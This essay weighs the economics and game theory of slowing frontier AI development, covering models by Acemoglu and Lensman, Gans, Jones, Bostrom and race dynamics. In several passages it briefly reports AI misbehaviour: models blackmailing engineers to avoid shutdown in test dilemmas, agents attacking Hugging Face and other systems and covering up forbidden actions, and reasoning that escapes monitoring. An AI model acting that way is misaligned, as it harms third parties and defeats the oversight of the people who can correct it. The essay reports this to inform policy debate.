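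### What nobody can take back

A company can withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published, because anyone may have kept a copy. Some harms are also permanent, whichever kind of model causes them.

When a step is irreversible and more information is on the way, waiting has a value that economists call option value. Suppose releasing a model is worth 10 if it is safe and −30 if it isn't, and there is a 20% chance it isn't. Releasing now is worth 2 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30). Waiting three months reduces the benefit of a safe release to 9, but if tests in that time would expose an unsafe model, waiting is worth 7.2 on average (0.8 × 9).

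The case for waiting depends on both conditions. If the developer could withdraw an unsafe model after losing only 3, releasing now would be worth 7.4, more than waiting. If nobody learned anything in the three months, waiting would be worth only 1.2.

### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back.

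Four assumptions do most of the work:

- The harm grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities.
- In every sector, the harm after a disaster is at least as large as the technology's output.
- People learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone is using the technology.
- Society cares only about average outcomes and has no special dislike of risk.

In the version where the two technologies differ only in quality and harm, a sector should switch when

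N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g₀) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g)]

The sector's output is N with the new technology and O with the old, growing at rates g and g₀ respectively. The left side is what the sector gains today by switching. On the right, μ is the probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is how quickly a disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is what a stuck sector permanently loses, where δ is the harm as a multiple of output and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

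The estimated probability of an eventual disaster, μ, falls with each year that passes without one. In the numerical example, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. If none has occurred, μ is down to 13% after ten years and about 3% after 40. The best policy is therefore to start with the least dangerous sectors, expand slowly, and speed up once the danger looks remote.

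Acemoglu and Lensman find, surprisingly, that faster growth in a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60.

Faster growth makes later years count for more after discounting, so a year's delay loses a smaller share of a technology's benefits, while permanent harm adds up to more. At a discount rate of 4%, benefits that grow by 2.6% a year shrink in present value by about 1.4% a year, so a year's delay loses about 1.4% of their total. At 3.8% growth, it loses only about 0.2%. A permanent net harm that starts at one unit a year and grows at the same rate as the benefits has a total present value of about 71 units at the lower growth rate and 500 at the higher one, about seven times as much.

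This is the best theoretical support for the idea that faster progress calls for more caution, but it is easy to overstate. The model describes how sectors adopt a technology that improves at a steady rate, not how companies train frontier models. It also breaks down if growth exceeds the discount rate, as it might under the runaway progress that worries Amodei. Even within the model, faster growth can favour earlier adoption at first, before the precautionary effect takes over. The 40- and 60-year figures come from the assumption that a disaster would take decades to appear, so they are no guide to how many months a developer should wait.

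### Growth in harmless skills

The result also reverses if the harm doesn't grow with capability. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024), faster growth is a reason for faster adoption in a version of the model with fixed damages. The same is true in the main model when the damages are small compared with the technology's output.

That gives some mathematical support to the common objection that a steep trend in harmless skills proves little. If AI were improving quickly only at chess, nobody would need to slow it down. In the best data, the steep trends are in mathematics, software and other work that a computer can check, and proving theorems faster doesn't make a model much more dangerous.

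Progress in software is relevant to cyber risk because METR's tasks include cybersecurity, and the skills that let an agent work through a long programming job also help it work through a long attack. Amodei considers Claude Mythos Preview proof that frontier models pose real cyber risks. He expects biological risks to follow soon, but the general trend can't confirm that prediction. Anyone arguing from acceleration to danger should show acceleration in the dangerous ability itself. The evidence for this is now fairly good for cyberattacks, but rising scores on a coding benchmark are a poor substitute for direct evidence about biological weapons.

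Acemoglu and Lensman think many of the feared dangers of AI grow with its capabilities. They also note that when the size of the damage is uncertain, even a small chance that it is large justifies waiting longer.

### Does acceleration also raise the benefits of speed?

If AI is about to cure diseases and make people much richer, faster progress strengthens the case against delay, but more for income than for cures. A one-month pause that pushes everything back by a month delays a cancer treatment by a month, whether the treatment was due in 2030 or 2035. Acceleration increases the progress that a developer misses during the pause, but it doesn't lengthen the delay. With income, people lose more from a month's delay when their incomes would have been growing quickly.

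How much risk that benefit can justify depends on how people value extra wealth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world where faster growth raises the risk of extinction, up to some limit. If each doubling of consumption improves life less than the one before, society should accept very little of that risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. Otherwise, society should accept much more, and the acceptable amount rises with growth. Someone who already lives comfortably has less reason to gamble on explosive growth than a simple comparison of incomes would suggest, while someone with a fatal illness would weigh the risk differently.

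Delay also leaves people exposed for longer to dangers unrelated to AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of a risk that builds up over time, and suggests that a safe superintelligence might prevent such disasters.

### Learning by releasing

The most doubtful assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is probably that time alone reveals the danger. They chose it for simplicity and left learning from early adoption to future work. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) examines the opposite case, in which people discover harms only by using the technology.

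In his two-period model, the chance of noticing a harmful technology in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and the technology has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 per period. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Adopting the technology everywhere in the first period loses 0.2 on average, but everyone then knows whether it is harmful. If society can drop a harmful technology, the second period is worth 0.63 on average (0.9 × 0.7 × 1), which outweighs the first-period loss. If society can't drop it, the second period brings another expected loss, and adopting it everywhere at the start is a mistake.

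Gans summarises how learning changes first-period adoption, compared with no learning. "Good prospects" means expected benefit exceeds expected harm.

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Faster | Slower with good prospects, sometimes faster with bad ones |
| From time or laboratory work | No change | Slower with good prospects, no change with bad ones |

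When adoption is irreversible, the best first step can be to adopt the technology partially. If the chance of harm in the example is 25%, so that expected benefit and harm are equal, the best choice is to adopt the technology in half the economy and see what happens. Developers often describe gradual release in a similar way.

Real use can reveal harms that would not appear in any laboratory. Gans mentions that AI in education may discourage students at first but also give them new ways to learn, and that a social media algorithm that seems harmless in a trial may change how millions of people behave. Delaying release would not reveal those effects.

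The argument is weaker for catastrophic harms, because the first clear evidence may be the catastrophe itself. The Hugging Face attack did much less harm than that, and researchers learned a great deal from it about how agents behave in large groups. They learned this by running a model, which supports Gans, but they ran it in internal testing, before any release, and some of the harm still fell on an outside company.

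Gradual release has the same problem as testing. The frontier keeps moving while the first customers find out what goes wrong, so the lessons, though sound, are about an older model. The case for learning by releasing is also still mostly theoretical and needs evidence from real staged releases.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning at once. It recommends an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. It proves that this cap gives the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know what the company is learning in private or how much risk it wants to take. If the company chooses to go slower than the cap, society is never worse off than if the regulator had controlled the technology directly. For experiments, Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier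 paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), similarly recommends a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on its scale.

Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limit should be for AI. In June 2026 they judged the 2023 call for a pause premature, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a lot. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following month. If the limit is adaptive, that kind of evidence is a reason to lower it, even if the earlier decision not to pause was right.

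### Defenders get new models too

Better models also help people find and fix weaknesses, and faster progress sometimes favours defenders. If attackers depend on open-weight models six months behind the frontier, the newest models used by defenders have a time horizon 1.8 times as long when time horizons double every seven months, and 3.3 times as long when they double every 3.5 months.

That advantage helps defenders little unless they can use it in time. A model may find a flaw in an hour, while hospitals and small companies take months to install the fix. The advantage also doesn't help against a frontier model that escapes its developer's control, because that model wouldn't be six months behind the ones defenders use.

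Holding back open-weight models, whose release nobody can undo, would keep them from attackers but also from some defenders. According to The Western Journal, Hugging Face advised other organisations after the July attack to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an incident, partly because the safety restrictions on commercial models can lock defenders out when they need help with an attack. A model that an organisation can run itself will often be open-weight.

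## What would a slowdown gain, and what would it cost?

A slowdown is useful only if developers have something to do with the time, which Amodei thought they lacked in 2023. He writes that slowing down to make that year's models safe would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, and in his view researchers can learn a great deal by watching these faults occur and testing remedies. He thinks the risk of a serious failure could fall greatly if a slowdown gave developers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used it to work on alignment.

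He doesn't say by how much, or why a year or two would be enough. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants the time spent on "operational excellence", alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Whether this work needs a slowdown depends on what is delaying it.

### Staff, time or a stronger model

Some safety work is limited mainly by a lack of people and computing power. Adding engineers would speed up isolating test environments, reading records of what agents did and writing new evaluations, and AI can do part of this work. A slowdown might free staff and chips for it, but a developer could also move them from capability research now, without slowing down first.

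Other work has to happen in order, because each result determines the next experiment. If a research programme has 12 months of such steps and 24 months of work that people can divide up, one team needs three years. Ten times the labour cuts that to a little over 14 months, but no amount of labour gets it below 12. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research that can't be done in parallel. If it does, Amodei's year or two is only a start. Public debate also takes calendar time, and Amodei lists more debate as a benefit of pacing.

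Researchers also can't study some faults until a model capable of them exists. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Nobody could have tested how well monitoring works on that model before Anthropic trained it. A delay between training and use gives researchers time to do this work, while slowing down before such a model exists only postpones it.

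A slowdown therefore helps most with step-by-step research on faults in today's models and with studying a new model before anyone deploys it.

### What recent safety research has achieved

Anthropic's work on blackmail is a good example of what Amodei hopes for. In 2025 the company reported that models from many developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers who were about to shut them down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* explains that the problem surfaced in Claude 4, the first model family whose alignment the company assessed during training.

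*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports several attempts to reduce misbehaviour in older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one test to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. But training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score there without improving its results on separate audits.

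So researchers found a fault in an existing model and had a promising remedy within about a year. It is less clear whether the remedy will work on stronger models in real situations. Lindsey's team wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Interpretability has a more discouraging history. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers found in 2023 that combinations of simulated neurons corresponded to concepts, and tens of millions of dollars then went into the field. By 2024 and 2025, different teams were producing different maps of the same model, and lie detectors based on the maps generally did no better than simpler methods. Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical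 problems, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now concentrates on work that should improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic's product monitoring already includes tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though the team does not yet trust them as a main line of defence. A slowdown of a year or two would be long enough for this kind of work to improve safety, but probably not for researchers to fully understand how the models work, which the field has tried and failed to do for years.

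Slower growth in capabilities should also make today's safeguards last longer, even if researchers discover nothing new. Developers currently catch much misbehaviour by reading what a model writes as it reasons. This works less well as models learn to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Lindsey notes that OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol.

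### How many months would the proposals gain?

The measures currently proposed would gain much less than a year. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long each would delay two milestones from the group's forecasts: an AI that fully automates AI research, and one that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

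| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide distributions. The estimate for the longer period generously assumes that the period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, the waiting period Amodei recommends would gain only a few months, while the benefit he describes depends on gaining a year or two. He would let a government agency lengthen the period substantially, and he proposes other limits as well.

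How much developers would need to slow down depends on how close the danger is. If models would reach a critical level in two years at the present pace, developers would have to work at two-thirds of that pace throughout to gain one year, and at half to gain two. If models would reach that level in one year, developers would have to work at half the present pace to gain one year, and at a third to gain two. A developer that waits before slowing down will therefore have to slow down more to gain the same amount of time.

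Delaying one step of AI development may gain almost nothing if the rest continues. Lifland estimates that starting a pretraining run six weeks late, while research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The developer finds better methods during those six weeks, so the later run makes up most of the lost time.

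### The overhang objection

The same catching up, on a larger scale, is the basis of the overhang objection to a pause:

1. A rule stops developers from training stronger models.
2. Chipmakers keep improving their chips, companies keep building data centres, and researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip.
3. When the rule lapses, developers can put all of this into their next training run.
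4. The next model is a much bigger improvement than usual, and nobody has had the chance to learn from the models that would have come in between.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against a pause in 2023, assuming that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy about 1.3 times as much after a one-year pause and 16 times as much after ten years. If better methods also doubled what developers got from each chip every year, each dollar would go about 2.6 times as far after one year and about 16,000 times as far after ten. AI could therefore advance by one large step when a short pause ended, but the advance after a long pause could be large enough to make existing safety work useless.

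However, the overhang by itself doesn't make models more capable than they would have been on the same date without a pause. If developers catch up completely after a one-year pause, people gain a year of study but face a larger jump in capability at the end. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much they learn in that year. Such a pause also does little to delay a model that would have arrived after it ended anyway, which matters for Amodei's hope of an extra year before the critical level.

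Regulators could reduce the jump by lifting the restriction gradually. Belrose replied that computing power for training would still grow faster during a phase-out than it would have without the pause, and that politics might make the end of a pause abrupt. The stockpile might also be smaller than she assumed, because companies would have less reason to buy chips they may not use for training, though they would still buy some to serve customers.

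Her objection is much stronger against some slowdowns than others.

| Slowdown | What builds up | Jump afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying release only | Chips, methods and finished models | Large for the public, none inside the company |
| Pausing large training runs while research continues | Chips and methods | Grows with the length of the pause |
| Waiting before using a new model in research | Chips and some human ideas | Small if the waiting periods are short |
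| Capping the rate of improvement | Chips and methods above the cap | Small while the cap stays in force |
| Banning frontier training, new chips and research on better methods | Little, if the ban holds | Small, but enforcement is hardest |

Pacing largely avoids an overhang so long as nobody removes the limit all at once. A six-month pause like the one the Future of Life Institute proposed would have produced a modest overhang, while a ten-year pause on training alone would have produced an enormous one.

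### Would safety research suffer during a pause?

Belrose also thought a pause would harm alignment research. Researchers improve a system by watching it fail, correcting it and trying again, and a pause would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she considered fairly well aligned already. She pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose models to test and produced theories that later proved of little use.

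This argument was good in 2023, and Amodei concedes much of it in his bacteria comparison. It is weaker now because agents that break into other companies' systems have given researchers plenty of failures to study, and researchers would still have those agents during a pause. The argument would become stronger again in a long pause, once researchers had learned most of what they could from the existing models.

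Later evidence has weakened another part of Belrose's case, that alignment would be easier than raising a child. She expected this because developers can read and change every connection in an artificial network, and she thought training would almost surely weaken any secret plan to do harm. Interpretability researchers have found that they can read trillions of connections without understanding them. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have since attacked real computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

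Belrose's remaining objections concern enforcement. She expected a pause in some countries to push research underground or abroad, which is part of the question of who would take the lead. She also opposed a worldwide pause because she feared that a global authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. This concern applies far more to long bans than to a waiting period.

### Medicine, growth and science

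Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he knows what a family can lose from a delay that long.

Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. A slowdown would lead to that many avoidable deaths a year only if AI were about to end death altogether. If AI will eventually prevent one death in ten, each month of delay leads to about half a million avoidable deaths, which is still a terrible loss.

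Going ahead without a delay also puts a very large number of lives at risk. The 62 million people who die each year are about 0.8% of everyone alive. Even if AI were about to end all death, a year's delay would on average save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, that threshold falls to 0.08 points. This comparison counts every death equally and leaves out future generations. Including them would strengthen the case for caution.

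These totals may also overstate the harm from delay, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials. For this reason, Bostrom doubts that AI just short of human level would quickly reduce death rates. If promising drugs are already waiting for trials, having more of them a month earlier doesn't get them to patients a month earlier.

Suppose advanced AI raises income growth from 2% a year to 10%. A one-year delay would leave people about 7% poorer at any later date while the faster growth lasts. Scientific progress would be delayed too, but much depends on whether researchers can keep using existing models. A pause on training would leave those models available, whereas a rule that also restricted their use would do far more harm and less to slow the frontier.

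### Jones on growth against extinction

How much risk is faster growth worth? In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises growth to a rate g but carries a chance δ of human extinction in each year of use. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

g > δ × v

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption at about $40,000 a person, so v is roughly 6. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the gain of 10% exceeds the loss of 6%, and society should use the AI. As people get richer, they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them, so v rises, and society should stop using the AI when v reaches 10.

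The timing depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption diminishes. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing (logarithmic utility), v reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit diminishes faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1, v reaches 10 after consumption has grown by 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. At an annual risk of 2%, the loss is 12% from the start, so society should not use the AI at all in either case.

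Longer lives from better medicine are a much stronger reason for haste than economic growth. In a second version, society faces the extinction risk only once, when it adopts the AI. With a coefficient of 2, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth. Infinite consumption would raise that limit only to 7.1%, but 10% growth combined with a halved death rate would raise it to 29%.

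Jones made up the 1% and 2% risks for illustration, and he assumes that waiting does nothing to reduce them. He acknowledges that delay may be best while safety research can still lower the risk. Lowering it could be valuable, since under his formula, halving the annual risk from 2% to 1% turns an AI that nobody should use into one worth using. Cautious people also seem to lose little by waiting. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 and a 1% risk, using the AI for the ideal 4.5 years raises expected wellbeing by only about 1.4%, compared with 12% under logarithmic utility.

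### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom accepts that waiting may reduce the risk of building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. The patient may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but not for too long.

He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold death rates at those of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would raise life expectancy at any extinction risk below 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth more than 40. When people can wait, the delay that maximises their expected remaining years is:

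best delay = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

The risk at the start is p, and r sets how quickly safety work reduces it. The annual chance of dying is m₀ (1/40) before the launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after a successful one. If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. It produces these results:

| Fall in risk per year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
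| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | no delay | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays make sense when the initial risk is high and safety work makes steady, moderate progress. If safety work is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little, and if it is very fast, a short delay is enough.

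Amodei's claim about an extra year or two depends on the same unknown, how fast the risk falls. With a starting risk of 20%, launching now gives each person an 80% chance of seeing a successful launch. If the risk halves every year, waiting two years raises that chance to about 90%, even after allowing for people who die in the meantime. If the risk falls by only a tenth each year, the chance stays at about 80%.

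The formula probably overstates the harm of short delays. It gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, but the real death rate is about 0.8%, because most deaths come in old age. At that rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that halves every year would be more than four years instead of 2.6.

People's interests also conflict. If waiting a year would lower the risk from 20% to 18%, a 20-year-old with almost no chance of dying that year should wait, but someone with a 6% chance of dying that year should prefer to launch now. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to want an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the ideal delay.

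### When should the delay come?

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research progresses at a moderate pace until developers have a system capable of superintelligence. Once they can study the system itself, progress is very fast for weeks or months, stays fast for about another year, and then slows. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach that capability quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years before full use. It is also better for developers to use test results to decide when to end the pause than to fix its length in advance.

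This supports a waiting period much more than a general slowdown beforehand. Amodei, who wants to slow down now, can reply that today's models may already be similar enough to the dangerous ones to teach researchers most of what they need. A plan to stop at the last moment also requires developers to recognise that moment when the commercial rewards for carrying on are greatest. The July attack showed that a model can do harm during the kind of testing that a late pause is meant for.

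Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people alive today. In the forum discussion of the paper, critics objected that this choice decides the answer in advance, since many people also care whether humanity has a future. Others pointed out that a badly aligned AI, or one that serves a few powerful people, could leave everyone else in a state worse than death. Bostrom replied that he was working out one moral view, not endorsing it as the whole truth. When he posted the paper, he also advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. These caveats did not reassure the mathematician Olle Häggström, who called accelerating AI in present circumstances abhorrent in *Full speed ahead*.

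### Stopping instead of slowing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers a slowdown far too little. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that countries should ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. As Bostrom reads them, they want a treaty with no end date but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

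Soares has compared building a safe superintelligence to launching a space probe, because engineers may be unable to fix either one after launch. Testing weaker models helps only if the lessons still hold for a model that can outwit its makers. If they don't, spending two extra years on such tests only delays the fatal mistake by two years. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on one test failed to improve results on separate audits, which gives this worry some support. But their more successful methods did carry over to quite different situations, which suggests that some lessons do transfer.

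Yudkowsky and Soares's disagreement with Bostrom is more about facts than his tone suggests. If the risk starts at 99% and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best delay of about 16 years. If the risk stays at 99%, the formula gives a best choice of never launching. Someone who shares their pessimism can therefore reach something close to their policy while caring only about people alive today.

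Lifland takes a position between theirs and Amodei's. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that even with AI helping, nobody will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but doubts that competent management and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

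If they are right, a waiting period would be useful mainly as practice and as time to arrange a longer one. If Amodei is right that careful developers can make the risks very small, a long ban would delay cures and bring little benefit. Which view is right depends on whether safety methods that work on one generation of models keep working on the next, and developers can test that each time they train a stronger model.

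### Could going slower speed up adoption?

Restraint might even help people benefit from AI sooner. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A hospital or bank has to trust an AI agent before giving it access to records, and a serious accident could make customers and governments reject even the safe uses. Removing a one-in-six chance of an accident that set adoption back by three years would, on average, make up for a six-month delay.

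The gain from a slowdown depends on whether the delay prevents accidents. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could create paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the real dangers, or could last so long that it becomes a permanent ban. Customers might hardly notice the delay if developers slowed the training of new models but kept making existing ones more reliable. If developers instead withheld finished products while developing new models internally at full speed, customers would lose the benefits and still face most of the risk.

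## Why does each developer keep going if all would prefer to slow down?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination is so difficult.

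Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two explanations. A developer might race even if it were certain that its rivals would slow down, because doing so would give it an advantage. Or it might be happy to slow down with the others but afraid of being the only one. Penalties for racing would solve the first problem, while reassurance that the others will slow down too might be enough for the second.

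### Two developers and one prize

A simple example with invented numbers shows the difference. Two developers compete to build a very powerful AI, and the winner gets a prize worth 100. Each can slow down or race.

- If both slow down, each wins half the time, and there is a 5% risk of a catastrophe in which nobody gets the prize.
- If both race, each still wins half the time, but the risk is 20%.
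- If only one races, it wins 80% of the time, and the risk is 15%.

When both developers slow down, each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.95 × 100, or 47.5. The table gives one developer's expected payoff in all four cases.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 47.5 | 17 |
| **Race** | 68 | 40 |

Racing is better in both columns, so both developers race and get 40 each, although they would have got 47.5 each if both had slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises without either developer being reckless or misinformed. Both know that racing together makes a catastrophe four times as likely.

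### When a catastrophe costs more than the prize

The example so far assumes that developers lose only the prize in a catastrophe. Suppose each of them also loses an amount L, because the catastrophe destroys their companies or kills people they care about. If the rival slows down, slowing is worth 47.5 − 0.05L and racing is worth 68 − 0.15L, so slowing is better once L exceeds 205. If the rival races, slowing is worth 17 − 0.15L and racing is worth 40 − 0.20L, so slowing is better only once L exceeds 460.

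If L is 300, the payoffs are:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 32.5 | −28 |
| **Race** | 23 | −20 |

Each developer's best choice is now to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Neither developer has a reason to break a slowdown that the other is keeping. But if each expects the other to race, both will race, with an expected loss of 20 each.

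A developer that thinks its rival will slow down with probability p should slow down if p × (32.5 − 23) is greater than (1 − p) × (28 − 20), which means p must be above 46%. This threshold rises to 89% if L is 220 and falls to 13% if L is 400. If L is above 460, each developer slows down whatever the other does, so no agreement is necessary.

When both race at L = 300, each would be better off if neither raced. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds the same problem in a fuller model. Above a critical market size, firms race to build AGI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

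### How acceleration changes the game

Faster progress can turn a head start into a decisive lead, which rewards racing. It can also raise the risk, which rewards restraint.

In the table, a decisive lead means that a developer racing alone wins 95% of the time instead of 80%. Higher risk means that all three risks of catastrophe double.

| Situation | Slowing is the best reply to slowing if L exceeds | Slowing is the best reply to racing if L exceeds | Game at L = 300 |
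|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 205 | 460 | Stag hunt |
| Decisive lead | 332.5 | 715 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Higher risk | 55 | 160 | Slowing is always best |
| Both | 107.5 | 265 | Slowing is always best |

The last row depends on how much the risk rises. If a lead becomes decisive and the risks rise by only a fifth, the game at L = 300 is still a stag hunt, but each developer has to be 76% sure that the other will slow down, instead of 46%. Acceleration can therefore make a joint slowdown both more valuable and harder to achieve.

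### Racing to the Precipice

In the two-developer example, each side can only slow or race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose exactly how much safety to give up. Their model works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random from between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
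3. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first AI.
4. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity in this model is closely related to L in the example above. A prize of 100 and a loss of 300 correspond to an enmity of 0.25, because losing the race is then only a quarter of the way from winning to disaster.

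When μ, the importance of skill, is large, differences in skill matter more than anything a team could gain by cutting corners. If no team knows even its own capability, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises when skill matters more.

The model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

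| Teams | Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0% | 13% | 12% |

Adding competitors does not always make a race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk. When skill matters a great deal, adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one will win.

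### Why knowing a rival's progress can be dangerous

In the model, teams' knowledge of each other's capabilities raises the risk of disaster. Suppose every team's capability is public and the leader is ahead by Δ, with a safety level of s, the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. The second team can overtake by setting its own safety level slightly more than Δ below the leader's, which gives it a working AI with probability of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the second team, where e is the enmity between teams. The second team gains nothing by overtaking only if s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader cuts its precautions to that level. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

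A team can't react this way if it doesn't know how close the race is. But publishing everyone's capability can have the opposite effect when enmity is low, as the table's last row shows.

In this model the higher score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add some. Their players are two states, and each state's chance of winning depends on its performance k (capability minus safety):

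P(state 1 wins) = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive the race is. A state that is ahead by 0.5 wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 95% of the time if m is 6. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety increases a state's chance of winning by more. In the paper's main numerical example, making capabilities public increases the risk only when m is above about 6. In less decisive races, this danger is outweighed by the benefit of states discovering that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile.

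Emery-Xu and colleagues use two Cold War races to illustrate how information about a rival can calm a race or intensify it. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had built 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Better information would probably have calmed that race. In the satellite race, the public success of Sputnik prompted the United States to hurry its own delayed programme. Two cases chosen to fit a model are weak evidence for it, but they do show that both effects are possible.

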